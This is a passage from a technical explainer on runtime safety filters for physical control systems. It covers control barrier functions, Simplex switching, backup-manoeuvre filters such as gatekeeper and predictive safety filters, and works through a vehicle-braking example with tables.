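Clipping the result to the actuator limits afterwards is not always safe. Suppose there are two actuators, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, the barrier condition is u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 2, and the desired command is (1, −1). The formula gives (1.6, 0.2). Clipping the first number to 1 gives (1, 0.2), which violates the condition because 1 + 2(0.2) is only 1.4. A quadratic program that includes the limits gives the correct command, (1, 0.5). *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) avoids an online solver even with limits by merging the limits and the safety rules into one smooth barrier function. The usual alternative is to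 keep the solver, which then has to be verified too.

### What has to be true before the guarantee holds

Hobbs and colleagues state two requirements. First, any command that satisfies the barrier condition must keep the machine inside a set S that lies within the constraint set. Second, at every state in S, at least one command within the actuator limits must satisfy the condition. A function h that meets the second requirement for some α is a control barrier function.

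The wall example meets both conditions. The inequality h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt) makes the set h ≥ 0 invariant, and every state in that set has x₁ ≤ 0. A permitted command always exists when h ≥ 0, because full braking makes ḣ zero, which is at least −γh. This holds for any positive γ.

The more obvious choice, −x₁ from the safety rule −x₁ ≥ 0, does not work as a barrier function. It changes at the rate −x₂, which does not depend on the command, so the filter could not control that rate by adjusting the command. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, describe the standard solution, a high-order control barrier function. The designer adds α of the first function to its rate of change and uses the sum as the new function. With α(h) = 2h, the sum is −2x₁ − x₂, so the new rule is that the speed may be at most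 twice the distance to the wall.

The command does affect this function, but the rule permits a vehicle one metre from the wall to travel at 2 metres per second, and at that speed it needs two metres to stop. The barrier condition at that state requires u ≤ −4, four times what the brakes can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution. Limiting the speed to 0.75 times the distance would work for a vehicle that starts 1.75 metres from the wall, because the rule then never requires more than 98 per cent of full braking. However, it would limit the vehicle to 0.75 metres per second at one metre from the wall, where the safe set from the braking formula allows 1.41.

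For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues think the key difficulty of the explicit method is finding a large safe set that respects the actuator limits. Given such a set, a suitable α exists. If no formula for such a set is available, a filter can instead impose barrier conditions along a simulated backup manoeuvre.

The condition also applies after something unexpected has pushed the machine out of the safe set. There h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. Wabersich and colleagues count this pull back towards the set as a source of robustness. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly enlarged set. The pull depends on spare actuator strength, and the vehicle has none. If h is negative and the vehicle is moving forward, the condition requires braking harder than −1. Hobbs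 and colleagues therefore advise keeping a backup controller for when the program has no solution, although the proof for the explicit barrier filter does not require one.

### The vehicle under a barrier filter

For the vehicle the barrier condition is −2x₂(1 + u) + γh ≥ 0. While the vehicle moves forward, this is a cap on the command:

u ≤ γh/(2x₂) − 1.

The filter sends the desired command or the cap, whichever is lower. Since h ≥ 0, the cap is never below −1, so the brakes can always deliver it.

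Start the vehicle at rest 1.75 metres from the wall, with full throttle requested throughout. After t seconds of full throttle, the speed is t and h = 3.5 − 2t². The cap drops to 1, and the filter starts to act, when γ(3.5 − 2t²) = 4t. The solution is

t = (√(1 + 1.75γ²) − 1)/γ,

which is 0.66 seconds for γ = 1 and 1.23 seconds for γ = 10. An ideal switch, one that watches the state continuously, acts at 1.32 seconds. The other columns of the table come from a short numerical integration of the same equations.

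| Filter | Starts to act | Distance left then | Highest speed | Strongest braking | Within 1 cm of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.66 s | 1.53 m | 0.83 m/s | 0.45 | 5.5 s |
| γ = 10 | 1.23 s | 1.00 m | 1.26 m/s | 1.00 | 2.5 s |
| Ideal switch | 1.32 s | 0.88 m | 1.32 m/s | 1.00 | 2.5 s |

With γ = 1, the command falls gradually from full throttle, passes zero at about 1.1 seconds and stays below half of full braking. It then returns to zero as the vehicle slowly approaches the wall at a speed close to γ times the remaining distance. With γ = 10, the filter intervenes almost as late as the switch, and the command then goes from full throttle to 90 per cent of full braking in about 0.3 seconds. In both cases, h falls at exactly the rate γh once the filter is active, and the vehicle never quite touches the wall.

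So γ determines whether the filter intervenes early and gently or late and abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the shape of α, and mention odd polynomials as an alternative to a straight line. With α(h) = h³, for example, the filter would start at 0.98 seconds, later than with α(h) = h, because the cube is larger when h is above 1. But the cube is much smaller when h is near zero, so ten seconds later the vehicle would still be 11 centimetres from the wall.

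### Approaching the switch as γ grows

For large γ, the filter starts to act about 1/γ seconds before the ideal switch. This follows from the cap, γh/(2x₂) − 1. At any state with h above zero, the cap rises without limit as γ grows, so eventually the filter passes every command there. At h = 0 the cap is −1 for every γ. In the limit, the filter therefore passes every command inside the safe set and brakes fully on its boundary, which is the ideal switching filter. When γ = 0, h cannot fall at all, and the filter brakes fully as soon as the vehicle moves forward. In this example, then, the two designs lie on one scale, set by γ.

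Whether this holds in general depends on which commands remain permitted on the boundary of the safe set. In the wall example, the only one is full braking, which the backup controller also sends. Having a single permitted command is typical of the viability kernel wherever its boundary lies inside the constraint set, because if some command could move the state back into the kernel from there, states just outside it would also be recoverable. Many proven safe sets are smaller than the kernel, so they may permit more commands on their boundaries.

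Suppose the engineer had computed the safe set for brakes at half strength, so that h = −x₁ − x₂². Full braking also keeps this set forward invariant, but on its boundary the barrier condition permits any command up to −0.5. As γ grows, the filter approaches a rule that sends −0.5 on the boundary, so the vehicle follows the boundary to the wall. A switching filter with full braking as its backup would send −1 on the boundary and begin to chatter. In the limit of large γ, the barrier filter matches the switching filter only if the backup command is also the permitted command nearest to the desired one.

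The claim also assumes that the filter updates the command continuously. Suppose it instead computes the cap ten times a second and holds the command in between, with γ = 20. At 1.3 seconds, h is 0.12, the speed is 1.3 and the cap is −0.08. After a tenth of a second at that command, h is −0.12 and a collision is certain. With γ = 10, the same step leaves h just above zero, at 0.002. A designer who raises γ to make the filter behave more like the switch therefore has to shorten the step as well.

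The designer can instead write the condition for discrete steps. In the linear version, h at the next step must be at least (1 − γ) times h now, with γ between 0 and 1. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* generalises this form to other functions α. If γ = 1, the condition only requires that h not be negative at the next step, which is the test in the region-based Simplex filter. The two filters still respond differently to a failed test. At 1.3 seconds, the Simplex filter sends −1, while the barrier-function filter sends −0.53, the nearest command that passes the test. That command uses up the remaining margin of h, so the next command has to be −1.

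The limiting rule is not a barrier filter. For any finite γ, the vehicle's command changes continuously from full throttle to braking across a band of states where γh is less than 4x₂. The band gets thinner as γ grows and vanishes in the limit, where the command jumps. The proofs for barrier filters assume a continuous α and a command that varies continuously with the state, so they do not apply to the limiting rule.

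### What "minimally invasive" means

For Hobbs and colleagues, the term covers one instant only. It also refers to the barrier condition, which is stricter than safety itself.

Wabersich and colleagues conclude that the filter may change a command that would never have caused harm, and that a series of smallest possible changes can add up to a larger total change than necessary. The vehicle example shows the first effect. Suppose the primary controller accelerates for 1.2 seconds and then brakes fully, which on its own would stop the vehicle 31 centimetres before the wall. Neither the ideal switch nor the barrier filter with γ = 10 would intervene. With γ = 1, the filter overrides the controller from 0.66 seconds until the controller starts to brake, by which time the filter has reduced the throttle to slightly below zero.

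Whether the barrier filter or the switch interferes less depends on the measure. When the request is full throttle throughout, the gentle filter changes the command by at most 1.45, whereas the switch changes it by 2. But the switch spends less time in control. In the first 2.65 seconds, the time the vehicle under the ideal switch takes to reach the wall, the switch is in control for 1.32 seconds, compared with almost exactly 2 seconds for the filter with γ = 1.

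Adding up the change over time gives a third answer. Since the desired command is always 1 and neither design sends more than 1, the accumulated change after T seconds is T minus the vehicle's speed at that time. After 2.65 seconds, the total is 2.65 for the switch and 2.3 for the filter with γ = 1. At that point the filter's vehicle is 23 centimetres from the wall and still moving. After ten seconds, the vehicle has nearly stopped under both designs and both totals are 10, so this measure does not distinguish the designs in the long run on this task.

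How early a layer acts matters to the people who work with it. For the F-16's ground collision system, engineers measured "time available", the time left before an intervention would come too late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started the recovery when they felt they had to. On that basis, the designers counted an automatic recovery as free of nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available. The filter with γ = 1 acts with 0.66 seconds available, the filter with γ = 10 with 0.10 seconds, and the ideal switch with none, so all three are under that limit. Hobbs and colleagues report a pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose all protection.

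Hobbs and colleagues also consider the size of the safe set, which is not necessarily larger for a barrier filter than for a switch. The published numbers for the pendulum of Wabersich and colleagues imply that the barrier filter's safe set covers about 19 per cent of the constraint set, against 17 per cent for their simple switching filter. Their reachability-based switch has a much larger safe set than either.

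They also measured accumulated change on the pendulum, with a desired torque that alternated between its two extremes for six seconds. The simple switch was among the filters that changed the commands most, and the filters with the largest safe sets changed them least. All of them made far more change than an ideal filter given every future command, which overrode the controller for less than two seconds at the start and then left it alone for the remaining eight. A real filter cannot do this because it does not have the primary controller's future commands.

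The designer also chooses how to measure the distance between commands. If a machine has several actuators, the designer must decide, for example, how much weight to give a change in steering relative to a change in braking. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) includes such weights in the quadratic program and lets them vary with the state.

None of these measures shows whether the machine still does its job. Suppose a robot on a flat floor takes velocity commands, and a round pillar of radius 1 metre stands between it and its destination, which is 2 metres from the pillar's centre on the far side. The primary controller steers straight for the destination. Let h be the squared distance from the pillar's centre minus 1. When the robot reaches the pillar head-on, the desired command points straight into it. The barrier condition forbids any inward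 motion, so the nearest permitted command is zero. The robot stops and stays there, although it could easily drive around the pillar. The filter makes the smallest permitted change at each instant, but the total change keeps growing while the robot stands there.

A slight sideways push would free this robot, but such a push does not always work. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, a filter can add several such resting points to a controller that had only the intended one, and some of them may attract the system from nearby states. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered systems whose state grows without bound or settles into an endless cycle. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) attributes the unbounded growth to parts of the state that h does not measure, which can grow without limit while the filter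 keeps h from becoming negative.

For linear systems with one linear constraint, adding the filter to the original controller produces a system with two modes, filtered and unfiltered, and the state determines which mode applies. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) studies when such a system still reaches its goal. One approach it gives is to design the original controller so that the filter never has to act, but an engineer who cannot change the learned controller cannot use this approach.

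## Filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre or plan ahead

A barrier filter needs a function h that respects the actuator limits, and for most machines nobody has a formula for one. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, write that computing the viability kernel is generally intractable because it requires solving a reachability problem, and that a valid barrier function is hard to find under several constraints and tight actuator limits. Sometimes even unlimited computing power would not make it possible to compute the kernel beforehand, because the constraints are not yet known. For example, when a drone maps a building as it flies, its map includes a wall only after its sensors detect it.

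### A small set and a way back to it

Designers therefore often use an implicit safe set. They prove safety beforehand only for a small backup set, such as the states in which a drone hovers. The layer tests any other state by simulating the backup controller from it for a fixed time T_B. A state that passes is called recoverable.

The recoverable states form a safe set. Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state and the backup controller runs for a moment. The rest of the simulated path still lies within the constraint set and ends in the backup set, where the backup controller can hold the machine, so the new state is also recoverable.

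*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes T_B, the length of the simulation, as the setting that enlarges the set of states counted as safe. When T_B is zero, only the backup set counts as safe. The vehicle's backup set contains the states in which it stands still or backs away from the wall. Simulating T_B seconds adds every state with h ≥ 0 and a speed of at most T_B metres per second. Within 1.75 metres of the wall, the highest safe speed is √3.5 ≈ 1.87 metres per second, so a 1.9-second simulation recovers the whole safe set there.

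A layer that tests states this way can either switch controllers or adjust the command. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) flew two quadrotors with a layer that adjusts each command to keep the reachable states within a known invariant set. They point out that the backup controller never has to fly the aircraft, because it is used only to certify that a safe continuation exists.

### One step of the learned command, then the backup

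The simulation-based Simplex filter differs from the region-based filter only in its test. It simulates the backup controller from the candidate state x_cand and passes the desired command if that state is recoverable. If the test fails, the filter can safely switch to the backup controller because an earlier test showed that the current state is recoverable.

When it simulates 1.9 seconds ahead, this filter makes the same decisions for the vehicle as the formula. With a one-second simulation, it also rejects every state with a speed above 1. It first brakes at 1.0 seconds, when the vehicle is still 1.25 metres from the wall, then alternates between full throttle and full braking every tenth of a second until 1.7 seconds. The short simulation imposes a speed limit that safety does not require, and the filter chatters at that limit while the vehicle is still far from danger.

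In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, almost the same rule is called model predictive shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the shield uses the learned controller whenever doing so leads to a recoverable state, and the backup controller otherwise. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, reaches the invariant set within N steps without leaving the constraint set. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) splits the backup controller into a recovery part, which brings the robot to a resting point, and a stabilising part, which holds it there.

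A simulation guarantees safety only if the model is right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the single simulated path with a region that contains the true path with high probability. A statistical model fitted to data determines the region's width. For a cart balancing a pole, the paper uses 99.99 per cent confidence regions, and the shield accepts a state only if the backup controller would recover from it with high probability. Safety is therefore guaranteed only with some probability, and only if the statistical model is sound.

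### Searching for the moment to switch

The one-step test can reject a command that would have led to safety. Suppose a vehicle travels at a steady 1 metre per second towards a level crossing that is 1 metre long, and a train will arrive in several seconds. The backup controller stops the vehicle in half a metre, and the backup set contains every state in which the vehicle is stopped off the crossing.

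When the vehicle is half a metre from the crossing, the one-step test simulates another tenth of a second of driving and then braking. The vehicle would stop 10 centimetres onto the crossing, so the filter rejects the command and brakes. But if the vehicle drove on for 1.5 seconds before braking, it would stop half a metre beyond the far edge, well before the train arrived.

The gatekeeper algorithm finds such plans because it also searches over the time of the switch. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, place it between a path planner and the controller that follows the planned path. At each update, it works as follows:

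1. It takes the planned path, which may be unsafe, and simulates the machine following it for a time T_S and the backup controller after that.
2. It checks that the simulated path stays in the region that the sensors have shown to be safe and ends in the backup set.
3. It repeats this for different values of T_S, up to a limit T_H, and commits to the valid path with the largest T_S.
4. If no path is valid, it keeps the path to which it committed earlier.

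The machine therefore always follows a path that has passed the test. The test only needs to cover a finite time because the backup controller can keep the machine in the backup set afterwards.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an aircraft that traces the edge of a wildfire. The safe region shrinks as the fire grows, and the aircraft's cameras see only part of it. If the aircraft can fly faster than the fire can spread, then flying directly away from the fire is a backup manoeuvre, and the backup set moves outwards with the fire. The published proof also covers bounded disturbances and errors in the estimated state. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm ran about 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control, which solves a full planning problem at each update. Agrawal and colleagues say the algorithm's main limitation is that it needs a backup controller and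 a backup set, which may not be available for some machines and surroundings.

Once the vehicle in the example is on the crossing, braking immediately is no longer safe, so it has to complete the committed plan. If the learned controller then commands a stop, the layer has to override that command and keep driving. The layer also needs the learned controller's commands for the next 1.5 seconds in advance, or else has to hold the controller to a stored prediction, whereas a one-step test needs only the present command.

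Agrawal and Panagou generalise the choice of T_S by minimising a cost that measures how far the machine departs from its planned path, instead of taking the longest valid time. The machine follows the plan exactly until the switch, so all of the cost comes from the backup part. The cost is never negative, so the cost of the chosen path is also an upper bound on how much worse it is than the best possible path. The layer can compute this bound while the machine runs.

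This version of gatekeeper was tested on a simulated formation of three vehicles that could turn but not stop, flying among 24 forbidden zones. The backup manoeuvre was to join the leader's path, which a planner had computed beforehand in about 13 seconds. Over the whole run, gatekeeper used 3.61 seconds of computing time, a barrier filter 9.49 seconds, and a general trajectory optimiser 302.65 seconds. Only gatekeeper kept every vehicle out of the zones.

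However, the barrier filter used the zone functions directly, and nobody had shown these to be valid barrier functions under the vehicles' limits. The result therefore shows how hard it is to find valid functions for such a problem, not that a barrier filter with valid functions would fail. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) develops the formation version further for urban air mobility.

### Storing the last plan that passed

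The methods so far assume that someone has proved the backup controller safe in the backup set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this assumption and allow the backup controller to be a neural network or an optimiser that may make mistakes.

At each step, the primary controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds further commands after it to form a sequence. A decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the machine satisfies every constraint throughout and would continue to do so for ever if it repeated the last command. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. If the module rejects the sequence or the check does not finish in time, the module keeps the stored one. In either case, the machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module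 removes that command from the store.

Safety follows by induction. The machine starts with a permanently safe sequence, the module replaces it only with another permanently safe one, and the remainder of a permanently safe sequence is also permanently safe. The proof requires the decision module and its model to be correct but places no conditions on either controller.

Suppose the vehicle's backup software crashes at 1.3 seconds. The sequence stored at the previous step contains thirteen full-brake commands followed by zero. The layer applies these commands in order, and the vehicle stops at 2.6 seconds, 6 centimetres from the wall, and stays there.

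A module that rejected every sequence would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the layer leaves the primary controller's commands unchanged. It does so at every step if the primary controller proposes only recoverable commands, the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. A faulty backup controller can therefore reduce performance but not safety, which depends on the module's check.

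The first test used simulated robots crossing a circle of radius 10. With seven robots, the backup controller proposed an unsafe sequence at the eleventh step, and the stored sequence kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module rejected proposals ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724, against a limit of 1.7. In a separate check, the module took about 2 milliseconds or less to compute all the positions that seven robots could reach under sensor noise or disturbances.

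The second test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which the researchers adapted from two aircraft to many. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a limit of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas with the module the aircraft came as close as 1,600 feet and flew much straighter paths. With fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, the networks alone caused a collision, while the smallest separation with the module was 1,500.5 feet.

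The difficult part is now the run-time check. The module decides every two seconds, and the simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. A single laptop simulating fifteen aircraft one after another could therefore look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. Designers also have to find a test for "permanently safe". Here, the aircraft had to be flying nearly level, with the distance between every pair growing for several seconds. The argument for this test assumes that all the aircraft then keep flying straight.

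### A barrier condition along the simulated path

A minimally invasive filter can use the same simulation. Kim and colleagues review this design under the name backup control barrier functions. The filter simulates the backup controller from the present state and computes the safety margin at points along the path. It then sends the command closest to the desired one for which none of these margins falls too quickly. The machine receives the backup controller's command only if that is the closest command meeting this condition.

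The filter has to calculate how changing the command now would change the margin later. Let φ_s(x) be the simulated state after s seconds of backup control from x. The sensitivity matrix Φ_s holds the derivatives of φ_s(x) with respect to x, so it gives the change in the later state caused by a small change in the present one. It starts as the identity matrix, and the computer integrates it along with the path. With n state variables, it has n² entries, so a car model with eight state variables needs 64 extra equations.

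Let c be the function that is non-negative on the constraint set, and let g(x) describe how strongly the command affects each state variable. By the chain rule, the condition at each point of the path is

∇c(φ_s(x)) · Φ_s · g(x)(u − u_b) + α(c(φ_s(x))) ≥ 0,

where u_b is the backup command for the present state. If u = u_b, the first term is zero and the condition holds, because the machine then stays on the simulated path. The filter adds a similar condition for the end of the path, which has to stay in the backup set.

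For the vehicle, c is the distance to the wall. Braking less hard than −1 for a moment raises the speed, and this carries the vehicle further forward at every later time. After s seconds, the extra distance grows in proportion to s, so Φ_s has the rows (1, s) and (0, 1). If m(s) is the simulated distance to the wall after s seconds and α(c) = γc, the condition becomes

u ≤ −1 + γ·m(s)/s for every s in the simulation.

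At one metre from the wall and speed 1, m(s) = 1 − s + s²/2. With γ = 1, the cap is 0.25 at half a second and −0.5 at one second, when the simulated vehicle stops. The cap is lowest, at −0.59, after about 1.41 seconds, when the simulated vehicle is already backing away, and the filter sends that value. The filter with the explicit formula sent −0.5 in this state.

The tightest cap is −1 + γ(√(−2x₁) − x₂), which depends on the difference between the highest safe speed and the current speed. With γ = 1, this filter reduces full throttle to 0.87 as soon as the vehicle sets off from 1.75 metres, whereas the explicit filter did not act until 0.66 seconds. Both filters have the same safe set, so the extra caution comes from the conditions along the path. A practical filter checks only a finite number of points, leaving small gaps between them.

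### Planning the whole recovery

A predictive safety filter has no fixed backup manoeuvre to simulate. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let an optimiser find one at every step. The filter solves for a sequence of commands u₀, …, u_{N−1}:

minimise ‖u_des − u₀‖, subject to

- x₀ is the present state, and each later state follows from the model, x_{i+1} = F(x_i, u_i);
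- every planned state is in the constraint set, and the actuators can deliver every command;
- the last state, x_N, is in a terminal set, from which a known controller keeps the machine within its constraints.

The filter sends only the first command, u₀, to the machine. The remaining commands serve as a backup plan and do not appear in the objective. If some safe plan begins with the desired command, the filter passes that command unchanged.

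The problem may have a solution at one step and none at the next. The terminal controller has to keep the machine within its constraints but may let it leave the terminal set, so extending the old plan by one step does not always produce a plan that ends there. When the full problem has no solution, the filter solves it again with the horizon shortened by one step. This version has a solution as long as the model is exact, because the unused part of the old plan satisfies every condition. If the full problem stays unsolvable, the filter keeps shortening the horizon by one step at a time until the machine reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller takes over.

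Suppose the vehicle's filter plans twenty steps ahead, each 0.1 seconds long. At 1.3 seconds, when the Simplex filter sent −1, the predictive filter sends −0.52. This is the closest command to the learned controller's after which full braking still avoids the wall at every planned instant. But between two of those instants, the vehicle goes about a millimetre past the wall. A small safety margin in the constraint prevents this.

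Margins also deal with errors in a learned model. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten every limit in the plan by a fraction that grows with each step:

ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε allows for the size of the errors and ρ describes how well feedback can correct them. Their theorem states that for every ε there is a model error small enough for the filter to keep the system safe with a chosen probability, provided the first problem has a solution. The filter can also restrict plans to states and commands where the learned model is confident.

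They tested the filter by having a learned controller swing a simulated pendulum upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The model started with a little data from around the hanging position. After eight attempts totalling 30 seconds, the controller had brought the pendulum upright without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

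With ρ = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and twenty steps, the last planned state could use only 62 per cent of each limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose these settings by simulating random samples, so the run demonstrates the method but does not establish the error bound that the theorem needs.

The guarantee also ends if the real machine drifts to a state with no feasible plan of any length. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the machine back to states where the original filter works. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) addresses the case where the model is a neural network.

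Planning every command lets the filter find recoveries that a fixed manoeuvre would miss, but a solver must then finish a possibly difficult problem at every step. Gatekeeper instead searches over a single number. In the formation test, the general optimiser let vehicles enter forbidden zones. Agrawal and Panagou attribute this to the lack of any guarantee that the optimiser finds a feasible path.

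### How often each filter leaves the command alone

Kim and colleagues compare the backup barrier filter, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper in a common notation. They define the filter-inactive set as all the states where a filter passes the primary controller's command unchanged, so a filter with a larger set intervenes less often.

Gatekeeper and model predictive shielding both test paths that follow the primary controller first and then the backup controller. Gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts, because shielding tests only a switch after one step and gatekeeper includes that switch in its search.

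The second result is that if the backup barrier filter is inactive at a state and at all nearby recoverable states, gatekeeper is also inactive at that state. The barrier filter would let the primary controller run freely for a short time, and the machine would stay among the recoverable states. A switch to the backup controller at the end of that time is therefore valid, and gatekeeper finds it. The result doesn't cover states on the edge of the set where the barrier filter is inactive. It also assumes a continuous search over switching times, so a practical search in fixed steps could miss a valid switch that comes before the first step ends.

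The review attributes the remaining caution to "safety evaluation on backup", meaning that each filter evaluates the primary controller by whether the backup manoeuvre would work, even when the primary controller would have stayed safe without it. Gatekeeper reduces this effect because the manoeuvre only has to work at some later time.

Searching for a later switch helps only in states where the backup controller fails but another safe path exists, as on the level crossing. If the backup controller can recover from every state in the viability kernel, as full braking can in the wall example, the search adds nothing, because every state on a safe path is recoverable with the backup controller.

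The review's test cases contain many such states. In the first case, a vehicle with limited acceleration passes a round obstacle. The primary controller follows a line on one side of the obstacle, and the backup controller heads for a line on the other side. In the plots, gatekeeper has a visibly larger inactive set than the other two filters.

In the second case, a robot must travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre is to hide in a side pocket. In the third, a car modelled with eight state variables drives at 10 metres per second in a clear lane on a five-lane road. Its backup manoeuvre is to move to an empty lane, but another vehicle is moving in the lane between them.

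| Case | Filter | Time under the primary controller | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier filter | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms (1.30 ms in parallel) |
| Highway | Backup barrier filter | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
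| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms (2.97 ms in parallel) |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. Gatekeeper sent the robot into the pocket once, then let it leave after finding a later switch that was still valid. On the highway, the other two filters made the car change lanes although its lane was clear.

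The figures are averages over five simulated runs per case, with random starting conditions. Panagou co-authored both the review and gatekeeper. The highway case uses a backup manoeuvre that is much more awkward than staying in lane, and the difference might have been smaller with braking as the backup.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding when the search limit T_H is short or the grid of switching times is coarse. A poor backup controller or model makes all three filters worse. A longer search also relies on predictions further ahead. On the highway, the average switching time was 6 seconds, the longest the search allowed, and the backup manoeuvre took up to 3 more. Each certificate therefore depended on a forecast of the other vehicle's motion up to 9 seconds ahead.

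## Why minimally invasive filters can also chatter

A minimally invasive filter changes a command only as much as its rule requires, so its output should vary smoothly as the machine nears danger. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters built on a barrier condition do this and eliminate chatter, but are more complex and need more computing. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, however, Jäger and colleagues give chattering as one reason for rejecting these filters in favour of a switching design. They argue that near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations in the state repeatedly turn the safety constraint on and off, so the command changes rapidly.

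A constraint that turns on and off does not cause chatter by itself. The correction starts from zero when the constraint becomes active, so a filter could cross that threshold a hundred times a second and barely change the command. Chatter requires a correction that grows so steeply that a small change in the state produces a large change in the command. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025), which Jäger and colleagues cite for their claim, traces the chatter to a narrower cause. A filter that acts only at fixed instants goes wrong near states where the command has no influence on h.

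### Where the output is continuous

The quadratic program's output varies continuously with the state if the desired command and the constraints do, and if some command satisfies all the constraints with some margin. The second condition is not always necessary. For example, full braking is the only permitted command on the curved edge of the vehicle's safe set, but the output is still continuous.

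The filter is discontinuous at one point, where the vehicle stands still at the wall. There, h = 0 and x₂ = 0, so the barrier condition −2x₂(1 + u) + γh ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every command satisfies it, and the filter passes full throttle. But if the vehicle is on the edge of the safe set and still moving forward, however slowly, the filter commands full braking. Two almost identical states therefore get opposite commands, at exactly the point to which the primary controller is driving the vehicle.

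Control engineers describe the problem with the relative degree, the number of times one has to differentiate h before the command appears. For the vehicle, it is 1 during motion, because ḣ contains the command multiplied by −2x₂. When the vehicle stands still, this factor is zero and the command appears only in the second derivative. Brunke and colleagues call a filter inactive at a state where the barrier condition allows every command the actuators can deliver. An inactive filter is harmless deep inside the safe set but dangerous at its edge.

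Designers cannot always avoid such points by choosing a better h. Suppose the safe set is bounded and has a smooth edge, and the commands push in fixed directions, fewer than there are state variables. Then some direction is perpendicular to all of these pushes. At the safe set's farthest point in that direction, the edge is also perpendicular to it, so commands push only along the edge and cannot affect how fast h changes. For the vehicle, the commands push only on the speed, and the safe state farthest towards the wall is standing still at the wall. Brunke and colleagues credit the general result to Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés and extend it to every level of h inside the set, up to h's maximum.

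If the safe set is convex, pushing the state along the set's curved edge also takes it out of the set, just as a car that drives straight leaves a curved road. Unlike a filter that acts continuously, one that holds each command for a fixed time cannot correct this immediately.

Several constraints together can also make the filter's output jump. Suppose a robot is exactly as wide as its corridor, so it touches both walls, and the primary controller commands it to move left at speed 1. If the walls are parallel, the filter passes this command unchanged. If the corridor narrows even slightly to the left, the robot cannot move left at all, and the nearest permitted command is zero. A tiny change in the angle between the walls therefore changes the command from 1 to 0. Some clearance on each side would loosen the constraints and remove the jump. The command would then only change direction more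 sharply when one wall's constraint took over from the other's.

### The barrier filter at ten commands a second

The continuous barrier filter stopped the vehicle gently, but a filter that computes the cap only ten times a second behaves differently.

Suppose the vehicle is at rest 1 millimetre from the wall and the desired command is full throttle. The barrier condition does not limit the command at first, because x₂ = 0. A continuous filter with γ = 1 would start to reduce the throttle after about half a millisecond. The sampled filter holds full throttle for a tenth of a second, which moves the vehicle 5 millimetres, 4 millimetres past the wall.

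The table shows the run from that point on. When the program has no solution, the filter commands full braking, which follows Hobbs and colleagues' advice to keep a backup controller for such cases.

| Time (s) | Position (mm) | Speed (m/s) | Commands the condition permits | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | all | throttle |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | none | brake |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0 | none | brake |
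| 0.3 | 4 | −0.1 | all above −0.91 | throttle |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0 | all | throttle |

The run then repeats, giving the same cycle of two throttle and two brake commands that the switching filter produced, but the switching filter kept the vehicle from crossing the wall.

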